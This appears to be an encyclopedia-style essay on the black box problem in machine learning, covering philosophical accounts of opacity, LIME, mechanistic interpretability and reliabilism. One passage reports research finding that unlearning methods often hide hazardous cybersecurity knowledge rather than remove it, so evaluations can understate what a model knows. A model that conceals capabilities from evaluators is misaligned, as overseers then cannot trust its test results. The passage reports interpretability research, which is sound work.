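# The black box problem: epistemic opacity in machine learning

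## What it means for a learned system to be opaque

The black box problem is the difficulty of explaining why a machine learning system produces the outputs it does. Such systems filter email, read X-rays, score loan applicants and write text. Many work well even though nobody, including their makers, can explain a particular output. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, where "epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, brought the idea to prominence in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), a book about computer simulation, and others have since applied it to machine learning.

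Even a very small system can have the problem. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), examined a spam filter that works from a list of 1,899 words. Each word has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the word counts towards "spam" or against it. "Our" has a weight of 0.500810 and "click" one of 0.464474. To classify an email, which here means to put it into one of two classes, the program adds up the weights of the listed words that occur in it:

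score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₈₉₉*x*₁₈₉₉

Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first word, *x*₁ is 1 if that word occurs in the email and 0 if not, and *b* is a constant that sets the threshold. A score above zero means spam.

Another program, not a person, sets the weights during training. It goes through emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than from rules that a person wrote.

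Anyone with the file can read all 1,899 weights and check the sum by hand, but it is harder to explain why a given email counts as spam. A reader who knows the old fraud in which a stranger in Nigeria offers a share of a fortune would expect "Nigeria" to weigh heavily towards spam. Its weight is −0.001861, which is close to zero and counts slightly against spam. Burrell also removed the mention of money and the word "please" from an email. Both count towards spam, so the score fell. A fall like that can move a message across the threshold without changing a human reader's opinion of it. The only reason available for the verdict is the total, which takes no account of what the email is about or what its sender wants.

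### Opaque to whom, and when

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the two definitions from which most later work starts:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to X at time t just in case, at t, X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements.
- It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

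X is a "cognitive agent", in practice usually a person. The word "all" makes the first condition easy to meet, since X need only be unaware of one relevant element. Both definitions are relative to X, so calling a system opaque makes sense only with a particular agent in mind. Only the first definition mentions a time. A proof that is opaque to a student in September may be clear to them by June, whereas study does not remove essential opacity.

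Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He distinguished this from the opacity of large scientific collaborations, where no single member understands the whole because the members have divided the work among themselves.

Humphreys does not specify which elements are epistemically relevant. He says only that it depends on the kind of process and that people may differ. For example, one reader of a proof may count a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to state. This gap in the definition matters a good deal for learned systems. If the relevant elements are the weights and the arithmetic the computer does with them, then the spam filter is transparent to anyone who has the file. A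 large language model is also transparent to its developers, who have all of its billions of weights, even though they complain that it is opaque.

One response is that having a number on a disk is not the same as knowing it, and nobody knows billions of numbers. This correctly classifies the language model as opaque, but not the spam filter, whose weights fit on a few sheets of paper. It seems better to call an element relevant if a person must know it to explain the result. The weights may then not be the relevant elements. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of tape but no way to recognize the turbulence or the temperature in it.

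Humphreys later moved in this direction himself, when he wrote about deep neural networks. These are learned systems made of many layers of simple units, or "neurons", each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a fixed function of the sum. Ratti (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys wrote of "representational opacity". People build the hardware and choose the network's general design, but the internal representations form in the machine, spread over many units, and a person has to infer what they stand for. The philosopher Carlos Zednik has proposed that each person's role in relation to the system determines what is relevant to them.

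### A computation slowed down

In the 2004 book, Humphreys considered a process in which a great many steps act at once, so that their interaction can't be described more simply. Humphreys concluded that the process would become transparent if the computation were slowed down until a person could, in principle, examine each step.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, disagrees. She thinks speed doesn't make a computation opaque. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, but it puzzles nobody because a programmer can read the code and the log afterwards. Size is a more serious obstacle. Checking every step of a long program might take more than a human lifetime, in which case the program remains opaque to every actual person, even if it could be checked in principle.

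Creel argues that someone who has followed every step of a computation may still not understand how the steps together produce the result, or how much each contributed. In her example of a neural network that classifies images, one could use the weights and the image to trace the response of thousands of neurons through the layers and predict the label, without learning why the network gets the image right or why another network sorts images differently. Tracing one path also gives little insight into the rest of a program, since the only path people can follow might be one that ends immediately in an error message. Creel divides transparency into knowledge of the algorithm, of the code and of the particular run.

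This reply counts against the thought experiment's conclusion but not against the 2009 definitions. If the interactions between steps are relevant elements, then a person who has traced every step but missed the interactions does not know all the relevant elements, so the process is opaque to that person, as the definition requires. Humphreys had by then also grown wary of "in principle" arguments. In the 2009 paper, he dismisses as a "philosophical fantasy" the suggestion that people could in principle work out everything in a simulation without computers.

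Creel's point does not extend to the spam filter. The filter does not need to be slowed down, since a person could do its 1,899 additions in perhaps an afternoon. Its score is a sum, so a word's contribution is exactly its weight, whatever other words occur. Someone who traces the filter therefore learns how much each step contributed, but still lacks a reason related to the meaning of the email and does not learn why training gave "our" more weight than "click". A deep network is harder to understand because the functions between its layers are nonlinear. The effect of one neuron depends on what the others are doing, so no fixed number gives its contribution.

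Speed may matter more than Creel allows when somebody has to act on the output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, writes of an inability to survey the steps from input to output "in a timely manner", and has in mind the person responsible for the decision. A loan officer with an applicant across the desk cannot wait until next week to read the log, as a physicist could.

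### Secrecy, skill and scale

People who call an algorithm a black box often mean different things, and Burrell's paper is best known for separating three of them.

One form of opacity is secrecy. A company or a state hides how its system works to protect a trade secret or to keep people from gaming it. For example, a spammer who had the 1,899 weights would know which words to avoid. The remedy is disclosure to the public, or to an independent auditor where publication would defeat the purpose. Another form is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, so publishing a program does not help them understand it, but education would.

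The remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between how these systems compute and how people reason. Training optimizes all the weights together, 1,899 in the spam filter and billions in a language model. People reason with a handful of concepts at a time and want each to mean something. Burrell offers no equally direct remedy for this mismatch, but she suggests keeping learned systems out of some critical uses or simplifying them, for instance by reducing their number of features.

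The remedy for one of these is easily misapplied to another. Publishing the spam filter's weights would end the secrecy but leave the mismatch, and someone with a degree in computer science would still see a score and not a reason. In Humphreys's terms, secrecy and lack of skill produce ordinary epistemic opacity, because a person could learn what is missing if somebody disclosed or taught it. Only the mismatch is a candidate for essential opacity. This is also why Creel writes only about opacity that remains for skilled people with full access.

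### Whether the knower is to blame

Lack of skill is a limit of the person, and so, in a way, is the knower's "nature", which is part of the definition of essential opacity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning neither comes from the knower's limits nor changes with them, so those limits cannot explain it. Alvarado calls such cases "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent".

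The claim about responsiveness suggests testing whether opacity shrinks when a person has better schooling, more time or a better memory. Kludges, which are patches that make a program work but have no theoretical motivation, might fail this test. Creel describes how they accumulate in climate models as scientists join one component to another. A reader with perfect memory and unlimited time could learn what each kludge does and still find no principled reason for it, because none exists. A defender of Humphreys can reply that a reader who has discovered this knows everything there is to know, so the model is transparent despite its kludges.

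Alvarado's objection has some force against the definition of essential opacity, but less against that of ordinary epistemic opacity. The ordinary definition says only that a particular knower lacks particular knowledge at a particular time, which is compatible with any cause. The definition of essential opacity includes a cause, the nature of the knower X. If a system's structure would make it opaque to every possible knower, it is odd to attribute that opacity to the nature of one of them. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard looks for the source in the system. He examines five properties that deep networks share and argues that each of two kinds of opacity stems from only one of the five.

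*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) also makes a more practical version of the complaint, arguing that overcoming a person's limits is not always the best way to deal with opacity and that Humphreys's definition does not capture this. This seems right even if every case of opacity does involve somebody's limits. If a program has grown too complicated to understand, for example, writing a simpler one, where possible, is better than looking for cleverer programmers.

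### More and less opaque

Taken strictly, the definition of epistemic opacity makes nearly every learned system opaque to nearly everyone, since one unknown element is enough. This makes it little use for comparing systems. Humphreys remarked in a footnote that readers could define partial and full opacity for themselves, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. A process can become less opaque to a person who studies it. It can also be less opaque to an expert than to a beginner, and one person can find one process less opaque than another. On this view, essential opacity is the limit, set by a person's nature, below which study cannot reduce a process's opacity to that person.

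San Pedro's example is a pendulum. Its angle θ obeys the equation

d²θ/d*t*² + (*g*/*L*) sin θ = 0

where *L* is the pendulum's length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. This has no solution in elementary functions, so in practice a computer works out the motion numerically, by a long series of small steps that nobody follows. For small swings, however, sin θ is very nearly θ. A physicist who makes that substitution gets an equation with the solution θ(*t*) = θ₀ cos(√(*g*/*L*) *t*), where θ₀ is the starting angle, and anyone with some calculus can check it on paper. Expert knowledge has here reduced the opacity to nothing.

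San Pedro considers the objection that what remains is no longer a computer simulation. He answers that simulation, in a broad sense, includes choosing and simplifying the model, though he allows that the opacity may only have moved into the expert knowledge. A simpler objection is that the physicist has changed the question. Replacing sin θ with θ overstates it by about half a per cent at 10 degrees and by 57 per cent at 90 degrees. The transparent equation is excellent for small swings but useless for large ones, which still require the opaque computation.

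San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity. Comparing two people is easy when one knows everything the other knows and more. But it is not obvious how to rank an engineer who has memorized the spam filter's weights against a fraud investigator who has never seen them but can tell at a glance why certain emails get flagged.

### Opacity of the learning process

The process discussed so far leads from an input to an output. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training is also opaque in its own right. By learning opacity they mean a lack of understanding of how a neural network's weights develop during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. Much of what happens during training still surprises researchers, even though they have full access to the algorithm, settings, data and code.

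Training a neural network usually begins with random weights. A loss function, written ℒ, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and the algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *wᵢ* = old *wᵢ* − ε · ∂ℒ/∂*wᵢ*

The last term, the derivative, measures how much the loss would change if this weight changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. The number ε sets the step size. The algorithm repeats the step a very large number of times.

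Stein and Raidl compare this to the complex systems of natural science, such as the weather, and find three shared features. The first is sensitivity to the starting point. A standard illustration is the rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), which biologists use, with other values in place of the 4, to model the size of a population from one generation to the next. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.53049, while 0.52 gives 0.99577. In an example from machine learning, Burrell trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits, then trained it again on the same data and got different weights. The network's inner units also didn't divide the task as a person might, with one unit for a horizontal bar and another for a closed loop.

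The digit recognizer is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping two inner neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not what the network does. The second run does show that the data alone do not determine the value of any given weight, so nobody can explain that value by pointing to a fact about digits. Stein and Raidl emphasize the strategy for drawing the starting weights rather than their exact values. They cite experiments in which changing the parameters of the random distribution shifted the error on new data by up to 12 per cent, or determined whether training converged at all. Few principled rules exist for choosing a strategy, and practitioners largely guess.

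The second feature is feedback. The derivative in the formula depends on the current values of all the weights, so each weight changes in response to all the others and affects how they change next. Stein and Raidl suspect that this is one reason researchers have no workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Without a theory, researchers generalize from experiments and face the usual problems of experimental work: designs that favour the result the researcher hopes for, poorly defined concepts, and statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold. Some published findings about neural networks have failed to replicate.

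Some sensitivity to the training data is intended, since a system that came out the same whatever the data would have learned nothing. But the order of the examples matters as well as their content. In one experiment, a network learning to sort shapes did better or worse on new images depending on whether, and for how long, it trained on regular figures such as squares and circles before irregular ones. Very slight changes to the content can also have large effects. Stein and Raidl cite work by Koh and Liang in which altering a single training image reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images, though the alteration was too small for anyone inspecting the image to see.

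Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is not a matter of access or cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible, because a training process without these features would be a different way of learning. Alvarado's objection requires a case of this kind. Stein and Raidl are plainly right about access. Their claim about cognitive limits is less secure, because for two of the three features they test whether researchers can foresee the general character of a training run without doing the exact calculation. A mind that could do the calculation in its head would not need to foresee anything. If Burrell had recorded the digit recognizer's random starting weights, she could have repeated the training on the same machine and got the same final weights. But neither she nor anyone else could have said what those weights would be before the run was over.

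## What would make a system transparent, and how far interpretability research gets

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency and argues that achieving one can be worthwhile even when full transparency is unattainable. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the system carries out, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

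A person can have one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps distant galaxies, once ran the same model in two standard software packages. They knew the algorithm but found errors in the code, unknown to other cosmologists, only when they compared the results. Creel's image-sorting network is the reverse case, since tracing every neuron does not reveal its rule. Neither kind of knowledge would reveal a fault that affects the balloon-borne telescopes used to measure radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip stored bits, so a program that everybody understands can return corrupted data. Finding that fault requires a record of the run.

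Creel's example of run transparency in machine learning is less clear. Google researchers repeatedly altered images of random noise to make an image classifier rate them as more like a dumbbell. The finished pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached, presumably because the training photographs usually showed somebody lifting the weights. Creel counts this as run transparency because it reveals a feature of the training data. But it also reveals what the trained network responds to, which sounds like functional transparency. The example is hard to classify because, as Creel notes, a learned system involves two algorithms, one that does the training and one that results from it. Engineers know the training algorithm very well, and people who call the system a black box are nearly always complaining about the one it produces.

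### Who is asking

Humphreys left open which elements of a process are epistemically relevant. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) answers that this depends on the job a person has to do. He borrows his framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system must answer questions at three levels. The computational level covers *what* the system does and *why*, the algorithmic level covers *how* it does it, and the implementational level covers *where* in the physical machine this happens.

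Zednik's example is a learned system that estimates the risk of lending to someone from data such as income, date of birth and home address. The bank clerk who types in the data has a what-question, and must know that the date goes in as YYYYMMDD and that the number to pass on is the one labelled RISK. A colleague in the back office has to know that a score of 0.794 means a high risk. The applicant wants to know why the score came out as it did, for instance whether a low income was the reason. The regulator also has a why-question, about whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk.

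Only the engineer has to ask how the system works. Zednik supposes that the system combines its inputs into categories of its own, one of which roughly matches "foolhardy". An applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme might look unremarkable to a bank employee and still be placed in that category. An engineer who wants to change this must find the category and work out how it affects the score. Where-questions usually matter less, since most systems run on standard hardware, but they can become urgent, for example when investigators of a fatal crash need to extract data from a self-driving car whose computer no longer works.

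Surprisingly, the framework treats why-questions as questions about the world outside the system. Let *f* be the function from an applicant's recorded data to the risk score, and *f*′ the regularity in the world that connects people's circumstances with whether they repay. A what-question is about *f*, while a why-question is about which *f*′ the system is tracking. Since the answer to the why-question is a fact about borrowers, Zednik says the person asking should be "looking out" at the environment and not inside the machine.

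Zednik illustrates this with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Nothing in a list of its weights would be labeled "cloud". Examining the photographs isn't enough either, because they differ in both tank and weather, and one has to find out which difference the network uses. One could test this from outside by photographing a friendly tank under cloud and checking how the network classifies it. Zednik suggests a heatmap, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the output. One common way to draw a heatmap works backwards through the network's weights, so in practice, finding out which features of the world a network responds to can involve a good deal of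 examining its internals.

### A simple model around one decision

The best-known method that works entirely from outside is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method supplies after training. For a refused loan it works like this:

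1. Take the application and make many altered copies, with a different salary in one, a different debt in another, and so on.
2. Run the original system on every copy and record its outputs, *f*(*z*) for copy *z*.
3. Give each copy a weighting π(*z*), which is larger the more closely it resembles the real application.
4. Fit a linear model *g*(*z*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*z*₁ + … + *aₙzₙ* by choosing the numbers *a* that make the sum of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible, while keeping only a few features.
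5. Report the features with the largest *a* as the ones that mattered.

Suppose, for example, that the risk score were debt, in thousands, multiplied by the number of missed payments. For an applicant with a debt of 1 and 3 missed payments, the score is 3, and the linear model that fits best nearby is 3 × debt + missed payments − 3. Debt appears to matter three times as much as missed payments. For an applicant with a debt of 3 and 1 missed payment, the weights are reversed. Each explanation is correct for small changes to its own applicant's figures, but neither shows that the system multiplies them. The first model would give the second applicant a score of 7, when the true score is 3.

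Creel describes applying LIME to a system that diagnoses illness by weighing hundreds or thousands of small factors. LIME gives the doctor a short list, such as sneezing and headache without fatigue, as the grounds for a diagnosis of flu. Creel says this provides a kind of functional transparency, limited to one decision, but no structural or run transparency. The original system never draws up a list of symptoms. The list can still expose a strange correlation, such as toe injuries counting towards a diagnosis of short sight, whereas a printout of the system's actual steps would be no use to the doctor.

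### Explanation or rationalization

Some critics think that using a separate model to explain an opaque one is worse than offering no explanation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, traces the objection to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) and to Boris Babic and colleagues (2021), who call such explanations "fool's gold". They object that the explanations are rationalizations, which give reasons that may not be the ones that produced the output and leave people with a false sense of understanding. Fleisher restates the objection as an argument with three premises: the explanation model computes a different function from the original, it sometimes gives different outputs, and a model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.

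Fleisher must accept the first two premises, and does, because a simple model that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary. He rejects the third because many scientific models have both faults. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. Real molecules do not behave this way, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for both assumptions, is more accurate. Yet a student who learns the simpler law understands something new about gases. Biologists likewise use a model of an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats feed unlucky neighbours. Such falsehoods, called idealizations, make a model simple enough to grasp, indicate what makes little difference, and bring out the causal pattern of interest.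 Fleisher thinks the idealizations in LIME's linear model do the same.

I find the reply persuasive on one point.

LIME changes the inputs and records what happens to the output, which is a way to find causes. If the fit is good, the features it lists do affect the score, even though Babic and colleagues say that the reported reasons need not be causally related to the output. The analogy with the gas law is weaker in one respect, because physicists know under which conditions the law fails, while a user of LIME knows only how well the line fits the altered copies. Some of those copies are odd, such as a photograph with grey patches or an applicant whose salary has doubled with nothing else changed. The defence therefore has to be established case by case.

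Rudin advises using a simple model from the start wherever it is about as accurate as a complex one, which she thinks is often. The explanation would then match the system, but some kinds of opacity would remain. Burrell's spam filter, for example, is already a linear model. Fitting LIME to its score would return the filter's own weights, which would still not explain why "our" counts for more than "click".

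In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the term "interpretability" is unclear. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. Fleisher answers the first objection by defining an interpretable system as one that the person concerned can understand well enough, but this definition does not address the second. For example, a regulator who suspects bias against foreign-born applicants can compare how often the bank refuses people from each group who are equally likely to repay, without interpreting the system.

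Krishnan's argument works best when people already know what to test for. Ribeiro and his co-authors describe a classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies on its own collection of photographs. LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. Testing it on photographs of huskies in snow would also have exposed the fault, but someone would first have had to suspect that snow mattered.

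### Looking inside

LIME uses only a system's inputs and outputs, whereas mechanistic interpretability examines what happens inside it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Its basic terms are *feature*, a property that the network encodes internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image, and *circuit*, a set of connected features that together perform a task.

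An experiment that Zednik recounts shows why one might need to examine a network's internal activity. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) trained networks to evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One can finish the inner brackets first, or work from left to right and flip the signs as needed. Both procedures give −1, so one can't tell from the answer which one a network uses. But just after the 3, the first procedure has an intermediate result of −1 and the second has 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such values from the first network's internal activity, and found a better match with the left-to-right procedure. This answers a how-question, but it does not show that changing the internal value would change the answer.

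Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) added that further test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. Its neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the neurons' activity using 30 million features, many of which a person can label. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing which features affected which others on the way to the output.

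One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorized the answer, "Austin", or worked it out through Texas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

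*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts a medical example in which the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph indicated that the model had used features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named, rather than simply matching one symptom with another. Suppressing those features changed its leading suggestion to decreased appetite, a sign of the alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. By contrast, LIME could have reported only which words in the prompt mattered.

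In Creel's terms, this is functional transparency about part of the algorithm, for one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model leaves gaps, which the graph includes as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them.

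The rationalization objection applies here too, because the replacement is a second model that imperfectly imitates the first. The method improves on LIME by checking the original model's internal steps. However, the way the researchers intervened guaranteed that some of the internal effects would agree with the graph, so they relied mostly on changes in the model's final output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

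### Reading single neurons

A replacement model is needed only if individual neurons can't be interpreted, which has been the standard view. A famous neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. He did preliminary audits of "neuron poles", the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity, in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started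 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, a difference he attributes to better tools and newer models. He thinks many apparent mixtures are a single job that has grown. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different measure in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron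 adds "John" to the output in both cases.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues help explain why such cases are hard to settle. They distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, here the neuron, from its *content*, what it stands for, and point out that philosophers disagree about whether inputs, outputs or something else fixes the content. They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. A biologist may study cells or organs, depending on the question. Similarly, a division of a network is good if it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does. On that view, Cammarata's neurons and the 30 million features could both be good ways to divide a network.

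Williams and colleagues also say that a mechanistic explanation must show how parts and their activities are *organized* to produce the result. A list of labelled neurons doesn't show this. It contributes to structural transparency, and an engineer with a how-question can use it, but the engineer still has to connect the many parts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they tested in another Qwen model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, but that still left 320 neurons in each layer for every word or word fragment.

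The result may also make other models seem more transparent than they are. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A model with readable parts is still not readable as a whole if an explanation needs thousands of them, which is the mismatch with human reasoning that Burrell described.

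None of this by itself answers the regulator's or the applicant's why-question. An engineer might find Zednik's "foolhardy" category and label it correctly, but would still need data on borrowers to know whether the people in it default more often. A neuron's position in the network also doesn't answer Zednik's where-question, which concerns physical hardware, unless the chip has dedicated components for that neuron.

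Krishnan's challenge also applies to these methods, and the early results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons beat a keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so someone who only wants a detector may be better off with another black box. They also examined models that had supposedly "unlearned" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. A low score on a test of that knowledge could mean that it had been removed or only hidden. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide it, and the neurons helped to show how.

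## Whether an opaque system can give knowledge and deserve trust

Interpretability research has so far explained only a small part of what a large network does. People who use such systems therefore have to decide whether to believe outputs that nobody can fully explain. One argument says that they should not:

1. A person is justified in believing a result only if he or she grasps how the process behind it produced it.
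2. Nobody grasps how an opaque system produces its results.
3. Therefore nobody is justified in believing those results on the system's word alone.

Most philosophers think that knowledge requires justification, which means holding a belief on good grounds. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) find an argument about justification behind Humphreys's definitions. On their reading, the epistemically relevant elements of a computation are the steps of a justification, like the lines of a proof. If that premise is true and most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, as Humphreys thought, then nobody is justified in believing most of what computational science produces, including ordinary weather forecasts.

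One can quibble with the second premise, since people may grasp part of how a system works. Most critics attack the first.

### Reliability without insight

Durán and Formanek start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing that a friend has just walked in, even though few can say how they recognize the friend's face. Computational reliabilism applies this standard to computers. A belief based on a reliable computation is justified, even if nobody can follow the computation.

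The difficulty is showing that *m* is reliable without following its steps. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations its designers gave it, and validation compares its results with measurements. Robustness analysis tests whether models with different structures agree. For example, one group compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one built from individual people and the other from populations linked by travel. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of similar methods and the knowledge of experts. Expert knowledge is weak evidence by itself because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

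Verification is hard to apply to learned systems. Engineers can check that the training code does what they intended, but nobody has written down the function the trained network should compute, so engineers have to rely mostly on validation.

Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a test to have reasons to think the test is reliable. For instance, a simulation that needs random starting positions is worthless if its random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

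Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and adds that reliability is a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other, was 0.954. Guessing scores 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original result was not a fluke of the method. Durán still calls the network unreliable because it has no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

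This verdict is right, but a reliabilist cannot easily accept the reason given for it. If the network correctly sorted new faces from any source, the lack of a theory of criminality would not make it unreliable. The better reason is that nobody has shown that it can sort them correctly. The network may have taken what Ratti calls a "shortcut", as the wolf-and-husky classifier did when it relied on snow. If the two sets of ID photographs differed in some irrelevant way, testing on more photographs from the same sources would not reveal such a shortcut.

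The answer then depends on what counts as an appropriate range of cases. Buijsman and Durán (2024) concede in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that computational reliabilism does not settle this, or how to combine the different kinds of evidence. Somebody has to work out both for each system.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

Medicine gives another reason to reject the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still give lithium to stabilize mood without being sure why it works. Doctors have also done harm by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Some bioethicists conclude that where causal knowledge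 is incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation. They add that a doctor's judgement is often opaque too, and harder to test than a program.

These examples refute the premise as stated, since patients and doctors can know that aspirin relieves pain. They support learned systems less well, because a randomized trial measures what happens to patients given a drug, while the usual test of a learned system measures how often its outputs match existing records. A system that matches the records more often may still do patients less good, for instance if doctors cannot tell when to overrule it. Those who defend opaque systems on these grounds partly agree. They want trials of a system's effect on patients before regulators approve it, and they want regulators to approve it only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

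### A forecast with a good record

Hurricane forecasting is among the most favourable cases for reliabilism, because each forecast is made before the event and its error can be measured within days. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that a learned system from Google DeepMind had predicted the tracks of the season's storms through 6 September better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30 per cent at five days.

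It would be strange to tell a forecaster to ignore this record because nobody can explain the network. The official forecasts draw on physics simulations that Humphreys would also call opaque. The record justifies believing only that a storm will probably pass within a certain distance of the predicted track, not that it will cross a particular town.

It is less clear how far that justification extends. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and failed when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. Part of one hurricane season contains few storms, so a forecaster has less reason to trust DeepMind's model on a storm unlike those it was trained on. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, sensibly propose that astronomers trust opaque methods only where other methods provide an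 independent check. Hurricane forecasters can compare the network with physics-based models, and a large disagreement would be a reason for caution even if the network is usually better.

### The asthma error

A good average can also hide a rare but serious mistake, a problem that Humphreys raised for reliabilism. The best-known example is a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors.

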